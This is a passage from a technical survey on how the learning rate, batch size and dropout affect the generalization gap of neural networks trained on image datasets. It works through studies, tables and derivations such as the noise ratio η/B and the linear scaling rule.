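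- With cross-entropy loss, a network that classifies every training image correctly can always lower its loss further by becoming more confident, so there is no finite minimum to settle at. The loss also flattens as confidence grows. Its curvature with respect to a class's output is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. *Product-Stability* points out that where the minimum lies at infinity, the edge of stability is a passing phase.
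- Sharpness does not always rise to the limit. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it does so only if the level at which it would stabilize is higher than its initial value and the effective learning rate lets it increase.
- Most schedules cut the rate during training, which raises the limit. A run that starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.001 goes from a limit of 20 to one of 2,000, so stability no longer rules out many solutions at the end.

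Experiments by Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that a network usually doesn't move to a sharp solution as soon as the learning rate falls. They first trained a network at a learning rate just above the convergence threshold, then continued training it at different low rates. The resulting networks had nearly the same weights, and the error stayed low along the straight line between them. The high rate appears to lead the network into a region where all the nearby solutions are good, and lowering the rate appears to lead it to the bottom of that region.

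In the reverse experiment, networks that had converged at a very low learning rate could jump out of their solution when the rate was raised sharply, and then settled at a better one. The stability limit predicts this escape when a solution is too sharp for the new rate. The result is direct evidence that training at a low rate can reach solutions where training at a high rate cannot stay, but it doesn't prove that those solutions are worse because they are sharp.

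### Which patterns the network learns first

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, offer a different explanation, based on the order in which a network learns. They wanted to explain a result on CIFAR-10. A network that started at a learning rate of 0.01 had higher training and validation accuracy for the first 60 epochs than one that started at 0.1. After the schedule cut the rate, the network that had started at 0.1 overtook the other in validation accuracy.

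They distinguish two kinds of patterns in images. Noisy patterns are easy to fit with a simple classifier, but they vary so much that a network needs many examples to learn them reliably. Repetitive patterns need a more complex classifier but hardly vary, so a few examples are enough. In their theoretical dataset, 20% of the examples contain only noisy patterns, 20% contain only repetitive ones and 60% contain both.

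At a high learning rate, the randomness of training stops the network from memorizing the repetitive patterns. It first learns the noisy patterns, from the 80% of examples that contain them, and picks up the repetitive ones after the rate drops. At a low rate, the network memorizes the repetitive patterns almost at once. It then classifies the 60% of examples with both kinds of pattern correctly, so their loss is close to zero and they barely influence the weights. The network therefore learns the noisy patterns mainly from the 20% of examples that contain only those, and it does worse on them at test time. Both networks end with a low training loss, so the one trained at a low rate has the larger generalization gap.

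Li and colleagues proved that a low initial learning rate can hurt generalization in a two-layer network with artificial noise added to the gradient. They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding an easily memorized 7×7-pixel patch that indicated the label. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% consisted of a patch alone, and 64% had both. The low-rate network learned the patch very quickly, while the network that started with a high rate learned it only after the rate dropped. On images without a patch, the low-rate network reached 70% validation accuracy, against about 83% for a low-rate network trained on the normal dataset, because it had learned much less from the images that came with a patch.

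Large steps may not be essential to the benefit of a high learning rate. Li and colleagues also trained a network at a low rate while adding random noise to its internal signals and reducing the noise over time. On the patched images, this network did not use the patch at first, like the high-rate network. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images without augmentation, the noise raised the low-rate network's validation accuracy by 4.72%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from randomness early in training, which can be controlled through batch size as well as learning rate.

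Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the account in more detail and agreed with only part of it. They built an artificial dataset in which any one of 16 features was enough to classify an example, and tested trained networks on one feature at a time. At low learning rates, the networks relied on all the features about equally and learned none of them well. Just above the convergence threshold, they concentrated on a few features, and did so most at the rates where final test accuracy peaked. At higher rates, they no longer learned any feature well.

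One study split each CIFAR-10 test image into four components, from the constant background color through broad shapes to the finest details, and measured accuracy on each. Networks trained with low starting learning rates did about equally well on all four, though slightly better on background color and broad shapes. Networks trained with the best starting rates relied mainly on medium-sized details. This reliance appeared before the rate dropped and grew stronger afterwards.

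Both studies support the idea that the starting rate changes which features a network relies on, but they disagree about which ones. According to Li and colleagues, a high rate favors patterns that are easy to fit, while Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that it can favor more complex ones if they are more useful for the task. The evidence on real images is indirect, because one study added an artificial patch to the images and the other tested networks on filtered images unlike any they had trained on. Concentrating on a few features could also lower test accuracy, because, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues warn, a feature that is useful on the training images may be misleading on the test images.

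### Recent sweeps

In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) varied only the learning rate, using SGD with a batch size of 128. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits) for 20 epochs.

| Learning rate | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, MNIST |
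|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 71.7% | 96.8% |
| 0.01 | 80.7% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 74.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 60.9% | 97.7% |

The best rate on MNIST is five times the best rate on CIFAR-10, so what counts as a high learning rate depends on the network and dataset. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 results. Three runs at a rate of 0.01 averaged 80.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and accuracy drops by about 20 points when the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

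The results omit training accuracy, so the generalization gaps cannot be calculated. At a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the gap could be anywhere from about zero to 39 points. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low test accuracy at this rate to unstable training, which suggests that training accuracy was also poor and the gap was modest. At 0.01, test accuracy was still rising at the end of training, from 79.6% after 25 epochs to 80.7% after 30, so the network trained at 0.001 had probably not finished learning. Its 71.7% test accuracy may therefore reflect too little training rather than a large gap.

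The CIFAR-10 sweep also shows that flatness alone does not guarantee a good network. The researchers' measure of sharpness, adjusted to depend less on the scale of the weights, fell throughout the sweep, from about 1,180,000 at the lowest learning rate to 95,000 at the highest. The flattest solution, found at the highest rate, had the worst test accuracy.

In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) trained 84 copies of an 18-layer residual network, already trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, varying the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and random seed. Higher learning rates went with a smaller generalization gap under SGD with momentum, but with a larger one under AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. AdamW also had larger and more variable gaps than SGD, and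 its solutions were especially sharp at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01.

It isn't entirely clear whether these results describe a gap in loss or in accuracy. Taleghani and colleagues define the gap as a difference in loss, but for their four best networks, all trained with SGD, the listed gap and validation accuracy always add up to 99.85% or 99.86%. A difference in accuracy would produce these sums if training accuracy were almost perfect. The paper shows the gaps for each learning rate only in a chart and gives no training accuracies for the AdamW runs, so some of those runs may have fit their training images less well.

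The reversal may occur because the same learning rate is effectively much higher for AdamW than for SGD. Adam and AdamW divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so each weight moves by roughly η per step however small its gradient is. A rate of 0.01 is moderate for SGD but very high for Adam. In the 2019 grid, the highest rate was 0.1 for SGD with momentum and 0.001 for Adam, and the AdamW rates of 0.005 and 0.01 are five and ten times Adam's maximum. The two optimizers could have similar curves, and Taleghani and colleagues may have sampled the rising part of one and the falling part of the other.

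In the 2019 grid, Adam also had smaller gaps at higher learning rates more often than not, within the range tuned for it. The grid's learning-rate score of 0.733 is an average over three optimizers, including Adam. Even if the other two scored a perfect 1, Adam would have to score at least 3 × 0.733 − 2 = 0.2, which means at least 60% of pairs were in the expected order, ignoring the few networks that failed to train.

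Sometimes changing the learning rate makes no visible difference to accuracy. *Position* (2025), which argues that many measures of generalization are fragile, compares rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam. The two accuracy curves are nearly the same, although the tenfold change clearly affected the networks' weights. If the generalization gap shrinks and then grows as the rate rises, two rates on opposite sides of the best one can give similar results.

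### Schedules and training length

The same starting learning rate can produce a good or a poor network, depending on how the rate then falls. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that a starting rate far above the convergence threshold hurt the network if they cut it to a low value in one step. Lowering it gradually, so that the network trained for some time just above the threshold, removed much of this harm.

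Training length also matters, partly because the convergence threshold shifts with the number of epochs. Short runs favor rates that produce fast early learning. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Li and colleagues, a starting rate of 0.01 did better at 50 epochs but worse after the learning rate was cut.

*Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures* (2026) compares schedules on CIFAR-10 across 30 architectures. Average accuracy after five epochs varied by about 10 points between types of schedule, but the best accuracy that networks could reach varied by only about 2. The best schedule depended on the architecture. The best of 3,938 variants reached 86.45% accuracy, so these runs were far from fully trained and reflect the speed of learning more than the generalization gap.

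Johnson and Zhang trained networks at constant learning rates to avoid the complications of a changing rate, and varied only the rate and the length of training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the loss gap sometimes grew at first and then shrank as the training loss became very low. Two networks with different rates can therefore be at different points on this curve after the same number of epochs, and the one with the larger gap at that stage might have the smaller gap later.

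At a constant learning rate, the weights keep bouncing around a solution until training ends, and they bounce more at higher rates. The last few batches therefore have a large influence on the finished network. Johnson and Zhang found that networks trained on the same images at a higher rate made more varied predictions, even when their generalization gaps were the same. Averaging the weights over many recent steps or lowering the rate toward zero removes most of this noise.

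Researchers who compare learning rates have to decide when to stop each run. Stopping after the same number of epochs gives each rate the same computing time, but can compare a network that has finished learning with one that has not. Stopping at the same training loss, as in the 2019 grid, makes the gaps easier to compare, but lets some networks train for many more steps than others. It also excludes networks that never reach that loss, including those whose learning rates are too high for a good fit.

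## Batch size and its ratio to the learning rate

Among pairs of networks in the 2019 grid that differed only in batch size, the network with the smaller batch had the smaller generalization gap 83% of the time (a score of 0.652). Keeping the learning rate the same matters a lot here, because a higher learning rate can make up for some of the noise and weight updates lost with a larger batch. Researchers held different things fixed when they raised the batch size, which explains much of their disagreement about whether small batches generalize better.

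### Where the noise ratio comes from

Take a single weight. Each training image has its own gradient for that weight, and these gradients differ from image to image with some variance s². SGD averages the gradients of B randomly chosen images, and averaging B independent draws divides their variance by B. The step then multiplies the average by the learning rate η, which multiplies the variance by η²:

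variance added by one step = η² s² / B

If the noise in different steps is independent, the variances add up. After T steps,

accumulated variance = T η² s² / B = (ηT) × (η/B) × s²

The product ηT measures how far training has gone, since a constant gradient g would move the weight by ηT × g. Two runs with the same ηT therefore move the weight equally far downhill, and the noise they accumulate differs only through the noise ratio, η/B. Lavie and colleagues relate this ratio to an effective temperature, by analogy with the random motion of particles.

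This calculation leaves out the slope of the loss, which pulls the weight back toward the minimum. On the loss ½λw² from the previous section, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ and adds fresh noise. The variance V of the weight settles where the two effects balance:

V = (1 − ηλ)² V + η² s² / B

which gives

V = (η/B) × s² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

When ηλ is small, this is close to (η/B) × s²/(2λ), so the noise ratio also sets how widely the weight fluctuates around a minimum in the long run. At ηλ = 1 the true variance is twice that estimate, and it grows without limit as ηλ approaches 2, where training becomes unstable. The ratio therefore summarizes the noise well only for learning rates well below the stability limit.

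### Where the assumptions fail

Hoffer and colleagues derived the one-step formula for all the weights of a network together. Their exact version replaces 1/B with 1/B − 1/N, where N is the number of training images. The correction is tiny for ordinary batches but reaches 10% for a batch of 5,000 out of 50,000 images. The noise disappears when the batch contains the whole training set.

The assumption that steps are independent is shakier. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recorded the gradient noise of a 56-layer residual network during training and estimated its Hurst exponent H. This exponent is 1/2 when successive values are independent, lower when a push in one direction tends to be followed by a push back, and higher when the push tends to continue. The paper found significant correlation between steps. Under its model of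 the noise, accumulated variance grows as T^(2H) instead of T. With H = 0.4, for example, 16 times as many steps would add only about nine times the variance, and runs with equal noise ratios would no longer have equal noise.

The variance s² also changes during training. Once a network gives the right label nearly all the probability, the gradient from that image almost vanishes, so the noise shrinks as the network fits its training data. Two runs with the same ratio can therefore have different amounts of noise if one fits faster. Batch normalization also breaks the assumption that the gradient of one image doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. The formulas describe SGD, whereas Adam rescales each gradient by an amount that depends on the noise, so there is no reason to expect exactly the same ratio to matter for Adam.

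### The linear scaling rule

With 50,000 training images, an epoch takes about 1,563 steps at a batch size of 32, 391 at 128 and 12 at 4,096. A run of E epochs has EN/B steps, so

ηT = (η/B) × E × N

For a fixed number of epochs, the ratio of learning rate to batch size determines both the noise in training and the distance the weights travel. This is the argument for the linear scaling rule, under which a researcher who multiplies the batch size by k also multiplies the learning rate by k. The network then takes 1/k as many steps, each k times as long.

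Hoffer and colleagues preferred to raise the learning rate by √k, which keeps the variance of each single step constant. They justified this by measuring that the random part of a step is typically orders of magnitude larger than the average part. The rules have quite different consequences over a whole run. The table compares them for a 16-fold increase in batch size, with every quantity relative to the small-batch run:

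| Change made along with the 16-fold batch | Noise per step | Number of steps | η × steps | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same epochs | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| η × 4, same epochs | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| η × 16, same epochs | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| Same η, 16 times the epochs | 1/16 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 |
| η × 4, 16 times the epochs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

If the large-batch network does worse in a first-row comparison, the cause could be less noise, too little training, or both, because the two change together. Only the fourth row isolates the effect of noise, but its large-batch run needs 16 times as much computation.

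As the batch size grows, the linear rule eventually raises the learning rate to the stability limit. A rate of 0.1 at a batch size of 128 becomes 3.9 at 5,000, and plain gradient descent at that rate is stable only where the curvature is below about 0.5, compared with 20 at the original rate. Hoffer and colleagues found that linear scaling worked less well than square-root scaling on CIFAR-10, although they note that other researchers used it successfully to speed up the training of a residual network on ImageNet. Lavie and colleagues describe a critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch hardly reduces the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. They say linear scaling works only up to a point, after which generalization can suffer unless other regularization makes up for the lost noise.

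### The penalty that started the dispute

Keskar and colleagues compared a batch size of 256 with one equal to 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 on CIFAR and 6,000 on MNIST. They trained with Adam at both sizes until the loss stopped improving, and repeated each run five times. Five of their six networks classify images, and all five had lower test accuracy with the larger batch. The two deep CIFAR networks lost about 2 and 5 points. A shallower network fell from 80.04% to 77.26% on CIFAR-10, and another fell from 49.58% to 46.45% on CIFAR-100. The MNIST network lost only 0.22 points.

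Each of these image networks averaged at least 99.1% training accuracy at both batch sizes, so the loss in test accuracy reflected a larger generalization gap in all of them. Test accuracy did not peak and then decline during training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

For the shallow CIFAR-10 network, test accuracy dropped sharply once the batch size passed about 500. Keskar and colleagues argued that large batches let the weights settle in sharp minima, while the noise of small batches pushes them out. They trained a network with small batches, saved its weights after each of 100 epochs, and continued training from each saved point with large batches. Starting from the first few saved points brought no improvement, so a few epochs of small-batch training were not enough.

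These results show that a large batch can widen the generalization gap without lowering training accuracy. The effect may not be inevitable, because a single training recipe can suit one batch size better than another.

### Longer training at a higher rate

Hoffer and colleagues tested this by changing the recipe in stages. Their large batch was 4,096 images and their small one 128, or 256 for the wide residual network. They first raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. Then they added ghost batch normalization, which computes its statistics on small parts of the batch. Finally they multiplied the number of epochs so that large-batch networks took as many steps as small-batch ones. Each stage kept the earlier changes. The table gives validation accuracy, measured on held-out images:

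| Network and dataset | Small batch | Batch 4,096 | Higher learning rate | Plus ghost normalization | Plus equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.4% | 88.20% |
| 44-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
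| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

Large-batch training trailed small-batch training by an average of 5.9 points across the six networks. A higher learning rate cut the deficit to 3.0 points, and adding ghost normalization cut it to 1.9. When both batch sizes were trained for the same number of steps, the large batch was 0.6 points ahead. Hoffer and colleagues report that the first two changes reduced the deficit from roughly 5% to 1–2%, but the table has exceptions, such as the shallow CIFAR-100 network, which still trailed by almost 4 points after both.

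They concluded that the problem is too few updates, and that large batches do no harm in themselves. However, the last column doesn't compare like with like. Equal steps meant 32 times as many epochs for most networks, and the learning rate was 5.7 times higher, so the large-batch runs had 5.7 times the ηT of the small-batch runs. A small-batch network might also have improved with a longer schedule. The results also leave out training accuracy, so they don't show how much of the original penalty came from a larger generalization gap and how much from a poorer fit to the training data.

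Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that the noise matters. They kept the learning rate fixed and multiplied each image's gradient by a random number with mean 1 and a variance proportional to the batch size. This restored the noise of a small batch without lengthening the average step, and worked about as well as the higher learning rate. Other kinds of randomness, such as dropout and noisy labels, did not reduce the large-batch penalty. Hoffer and colleagues explain that these change the pattern of the noise across the weights as well as its strength.

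Hoffer and colleagues explain why the number of steps matters by treating the weights as a particle moving randomly over a rough landscape. At every batch size, the distance of the weights from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. A particle moves this way if it has to cross ever higher barriers to get further, since the time each crossing takes is exponential in the barrier's height. If the flat minima lie far away, a run with few steps stops before it reaches one. The logarithmic growth is weak evidence for this theory, because they also point out that logistic regression on separable data shows the same growth, and its loss has no barriers.

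### Tuning every batch size

In 2018, Christopher Shallue and colleagues compared batch sizes after tuning the learning rate and other training settings separately for each one. They mainly measured how many training steps a network needs to reach a target error on held-out data. They found no evidence that larger batches harm performance on such data, and attributed much of the earlier disagreement to differences in tuning and computing budgets. Because they tuned for test performance, their results are weaker evidence about the generalization gap.

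In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained modern networks on CIFAR-10 with the whole training set in every batch, which removed the noise from batch sampling. With explicit regularization and a longer, carefully tuned schedule, the networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. This contradicts Johannsen's conclusion that the randomness of small batches is essential, since other regularization can replace it.

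In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) tested whether the penalty depends on choices that researchers usually make once and don't revisit. They varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192, the learning rate from 0.0001 to about 0.3, the type of network (AlexNet, VGG or ResNet) and the dataset (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet). After a first set of runs, they fitted a statistical model to predict test accuracy for every combination, then chose the new runs that would most reduce the model's uncertainty.

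Of 224 runs, Bell and colleagues discarded 9 that failed to converge and another 115 that did not reach 99% training accuracy. The generalization gap of each of the remaining 100 networks is therefore within a point of 100 minus its test accuracy. In the raw results, test accuracy had almost no correlation with the learning rate (0.08) and a weak negative one with batch size (−0.2). But in the fitted model, for both CIFAR datasets and all three types of network, test accuracy stayed on a plateau as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, and fell when either was too large for the other.

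Bell and colleagues read this as support for linear scaling and found no consistent penalty once they accounted for the learning rate. I would put less weight on this than they do, for three reasons:

- The formal test for an interaction between the two settings was weak. The data were only 1.7 times as probable under a model with an interaction as under one without it, and 2.9 times without the Tiny ImageNet runs.
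- The Tiny ImageNet runs failed. Of 42 networks, 22 fit the training images, and none of those exceeded 1% test accuracy.
- The largest batches could not reach the noise ratios of ordinary recipes. With a maximum rate of about 0.3, a batch of 8,192 has the same ratio as a batch of 128 with a rate of 0.005, which is 20 times below the common choice of 0.1.

### A larger batch at an unchanged learning rate

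*A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* covers the opposite case, in which nothing makes up for the larger batch. Every network started at a learning rate of 0.1 and trained for a fixed number of epochs, 200 on CIFAR and 60 on Fashion-MNIST. The paper gives training and test errors, which convert into these accuracies and gaps:

| Network and dataset | Batch size | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
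|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 99.98% | 73.03% | 26.95 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 2,048 | 99.93% | 64.71% | 35.22 |
| 56-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 99.44% | 72.03% | 27.41 |
| 56-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 97.00% | 64.08% | 32.92 |
| 56-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2,048 | 92.92% | 60.81% | 32.11 |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 128 | 100.00% | 92.26% | 7.74 |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 2,048 | 99.77% | 91.43% | 8.34 |
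| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 8,192 | 94.19% | 89.55% | 4.64 |

Test accuracy always falls as the batch grows, but the generalization gap changes differently in each network. VGG-16 still fits its training images well, so nearly all of its 8-point loss in test accuracy comes from a larger gap. The residual network loses 11 points between batch sizes of 64 and 2,048. Fewer than 5 of them come from a larger gap, and the rest come from lower training accuracy. LeNet-5 has its smallest gap at the largest batch size, where its test accuracy is also lowest. At a batch size of 8,192, it trained for only about 440 steps, compared with about 28,000 at 128.

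The paper attributes the penalty to poor optimization. As the batch grows, the matrix of a layer's outputs has more singular values close to zero, which means that the outputs vary very little in some directions. The paper argues that this makes training numerically unstable. But a larger batch also makes the matrix larger, which can by itself add small singular values, so the correlation is not strong evidence for the mechanism.

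A simpler experiment in the same paper is more convincing. LeNet-5 networks that started with batches of 4,096 to 24,576 and switched to 128 during training ended with test errors between 7.50% and 7.85%, compared with 7.74% for a network that used 128 throughout. On this easy dataset, starting with a large batch did not meaningfully raise the final test error, as long as training then switched to a small one.

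### Sweeps that vary both settings

If the gap depends only on the noise ratio, networks with different learning rates and batch sizes but the same ratio should have the same gap. Gomez-Uribe (2022), in *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a residual network of 2.8 million weights, using SGD with momentum and a learning rate that fell smoothly during training. For each random seed, Gomez-Uribe drew a new training set of 50,000 from all 60,000 images, so the spread between runs includes variation from which images were drawn. Each value of the ratio had at least three seeds.

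Training accuracy, test accuracy and the loss gap each lined up along a single curve when plotted against the ratio. At low ratios, training accuracy was essentially 100% and the loss gap followed

loss gap ≈ a / (η/B) + b

with positive constants a and b. Doubling the ratio halves the part of the gap above the floor b, so each further increase brings a smaller gain. At higher ratios, training accuracy began to fall, and test accuracy peaked at an intermediate ratio and then declined. The gap shrank a second time at the highest ratios, but by then the networks were fitting worse. This is the same curve as for the learning rate alone.

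Fengxiang He, Tongliang Liu and Dacheng Tao had reached a similar conclusion in their 2019 paper *Control Batch Size and Learning Rate to Generalize Well*. They trained 1,600 residual and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that test accuracy tends to fall as the ratio of batch size to learning rate rises. Without the second half of Gomez-Uribe's curve, that result would suggest raising the learning rate indefinitely.

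In the most recent of these sweeps, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, trained six copies of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for each setting, each on a different random part of the training set. The loss gap shrank as the batch size fell. They measured it with a capped cross-entropy, which limits how much one confident mistake can add, so the result does not translate directly into points of accuracy. They also computed an older theoretical bound on the gap that adds up the variance of the gradients over all steps. This bound rose as the gap shrank, because smaller batches have noisier gradients. Noise alone therefore does not guarantee a small gap, and any benefit must depend on where the noise moves the weights.

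The 2019 grid also allows a rough check of the ratio. Its learning rates span a factor of 10 and its batch sizes a factor of 4. If only the logarithm of the ratio mattered, the gap would differ between batch sizes by about 60% as much, on average, as it does between learning rates. The differences estimated earlier for CIFAR-10, 1.4 and 2.1 points, give 67%, and those for SVHN give about 80%. Chance differences between runs inflate both averages and push the percentage toward 100%, so the agreement is reasonable but far from proof.

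When a sweep fixes the number of epochs, the ratio of learning rate to batch size also determines ηT, the learning rate times the number of steps. A generalization gap that varies with the ratio could therefore reflect the amount of training as easily as the gradient noise. The 2019 grid avoids part of this problem by training to a target loss.

### What retuning leaves

Critics object that researchers often applied the large-batch remedies only to large batches. *A New Perspective* notes that later work found that ghost normalization, linear scaling and gradual learning-rate warm-up also improve small-batch networks. By the critics' standard, a remedy eliminates the large-batch penalty only if a small-batch network given the same treatment does no better.

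There may also be batch sizes above which no retuning helps. The same paper cites experiments in which warm-up, various scaling rules and optimizers, and much longer training could not match small-batch accuracy at batch sizes above about 16,000 on MNIST, 25,000 on CIFAR-10 and 128,000 on ImageNet. With a batch of 819,200, a 50-layer residual network reached at most 71.8% test accuracy on ImageNet after 10,000 epochs, against 76.1% for a batch of 256 in under 100 epochs. The large-batch run took only about 15,000 steps, while the small-batch run could take more than 400,000. This result shows a practical limit but doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the number of steps.

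One experiment shows that the effect of batch size can depend on the labels. In *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) trained an eight-layer network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10, using Adam and batch sizes from 256 to 4,096. They tuned the learning rate for each batch size and ran the best setting with three seeds. One schedule had 40 epochs for every batch size. The other had 40 × √(B/256) epochs, where B is the batch size. At a batch size of 4,096, this gives 160 epochs but only a quarter as many steps as at 256.

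On clean labels, test accuracy fell as the batch size grew, and at 4,096 it was 78.84% even with the longer schedule. Penalizing how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights raised this to about 81.5%. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones, the larger batches with the longer schedule beat the batch of 256 on correctly labelled test images. The larger-batch runs may have memorized fewer of the wrong labels because they took fewer steps, but the experiment doesn't test this.

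The generalization gap is a poor guide in that setting. A network that learned the true classes and ignored every wrong label would score at most 80% on its training labels but could score higher on the clean test images, giving it a negative gap.

Batch size may hardly matter on easy data. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST with two fixed learning rates, and the test error was only about 6% lower with a batch ten times as large.

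The claim that smaller batches generalize better holds up well for networks trained with the same learning rate and either the same number of epochs or the same final training loss. Retuning the learning rate removes much of the difference for batches up to a few thousand images, and longer training or explicit regularization can remove most of the rest. Small batches still have a clear advantage because they need less computation to reach the same result. In the experiments of Hoffer and colleagues, the large batches needed 16 or 32 times as many passes through the data to catch up.

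## Dropout

In the 2019 grid, the network with more dropout had the smaller generalization gap in 98% of pairs, which was more consistent than the result for any other hyperparameter. Dropout is much less reliable at raising test accuracy. It makes the training images harder to fit, so lower training accuracy usually accounts for part of the reduction in the gap, and sometimes for all of it.

### The mask and the rescaling

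Dropout acts on the outputs of a chosen layer. Let q be the keep probability, which is 1 minus the dropout rate. For every image at every training step, the software draws a random mask with one entry m_j per output. The entry is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The next layer then receives

(m_j / q) × a_j

in place of the original output a_j. Suppose four outputs are 2, 1, 3 and 4, the dropout rate is 0.5 and the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1. The next layer receives 4, 0, 0 and 8.

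Dropout keeps each output a_j with probability q and divides the kept outputs by q, so each output's mean over many masks is still a_j. A dropped output passes no gradient back, so the image doesn't change the weights leading into that output at that step.

After training, the network uses every output at its normal size, without the mask or rescaling. Some versions instead leave the surviving outputs unscaled during training and multiply all outputs by the keep probability q at test time. Papers also differ in whether they report the probability of dropping an output or of keeping it, so a value of 0.8 can mean dropping about 80% of outputs or about 20%.

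A layer with n outputs has 2^n possible dropout masks, and training rarely repeats one. The usual intuition is that each output has to be useful alongside many different subsets of the others, so the network can't build combinations that work only on particular training images.

### The exact penalty in linear regression

For linear regression, a short calculation gives the exact effect of dropout on the average loss. The model predicts ŷ = Σ w_j x_j from inputs x_j, and dropout on the inputs turns this into

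ŷ_drop = Σ w_j x_j (m_j / q)

Each m_j has variance q(1 − q), so m_j / q has mean 1 and variance q(1 − q)/q² = (1 − q)/q. The masks are independent, so ŷ_drop has mean ŷ and variance

((1 − q)/q) × Σ w_j² x_j²

The average squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance:

average of (y − ŷ_drop)² = (y − ŷ)² + ((1 − q)/q) × Σ w_j² x_j²

Averaging over the training examples gives

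dropout loss = ordinary loss + ((1 − q)/q) × Σ w_j² s_j

where s_j is the mean of x_j² over the training set. Dropout therefore adds a penalty on squared weights, scaled by the size of each input. The factor (1 − q)/q is 0 without dropout, 1/3 at a rate of 0.25, 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9, so the same increase in the rate matters much more at the high end.

Ordinary weight decay leaves out s_j. If an input doubles and its weight halves, the prediction and the dropout penalty stay the same, but the weight decay penalty on that weight falls to a quarter.

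The dropout penalty can stop a model from fitting training data that it could otherwise fit exactly. For example, suppose a linear model has one training example with two inputs, both equal to 1, and a target of 1. Weights of 1 and 0 fit it exactly, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so dropout favors spreading the weight across both inputs. But the weights that minimize the dropout loss are 1/3 and 1/3, which give a prediction of only 2/3 with dropout off.

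### What carries over to deep networks

In a deep network, the weighted sum entering a unit is also linear in the previous layer's outputs a_j. So when those outputs are fixed, dropout leaves the mean of the sum unchanged and adds variance ((1 − q)/q) Σ w_j² a_j², as in regression. But the extra loss is no longer a simple penalty on the weights.

One reason is that the units are not linear. Most networks use ReLU, which passes positive values through and turns negative ones into 0. If noise makes a unit's input 1 or −1 with equal probability, the mean input is 0, but the mean output after ReLU is 0.5. The finished network therefore only approximates the average of the masked networks used in training.

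The loss also differs. When dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, the class scores are linear in the masked outputs and cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the average dropout loss can't be lower than the ordinary loss. With two classes, the extra loss is roughly

½ × p(1 − p) × (variance of the score)

where p is the predicted probability of one class. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero as the network becomes confident, so dropout costs most on images the network is unsure about. A network can lower this cost by becoming more confident as well as by shrinking its weights, and regression has no such option. It can also change the outputs a_j, since it learns those too.

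Dropout noise accumulates across masked layers. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) analyzes wide, fully connected networks before training. With ReLU units and the usual initial weights, each masked layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by 1/q, where q is the fraction of units kept. At a dropout rate of 0.3, three masked layers would multiply it by about 3 and eight by about 17. Training and normalization both change these figures, but the dependence on depth shows why the same dropout rate can have a mild effect in one network and a severe effect in another.

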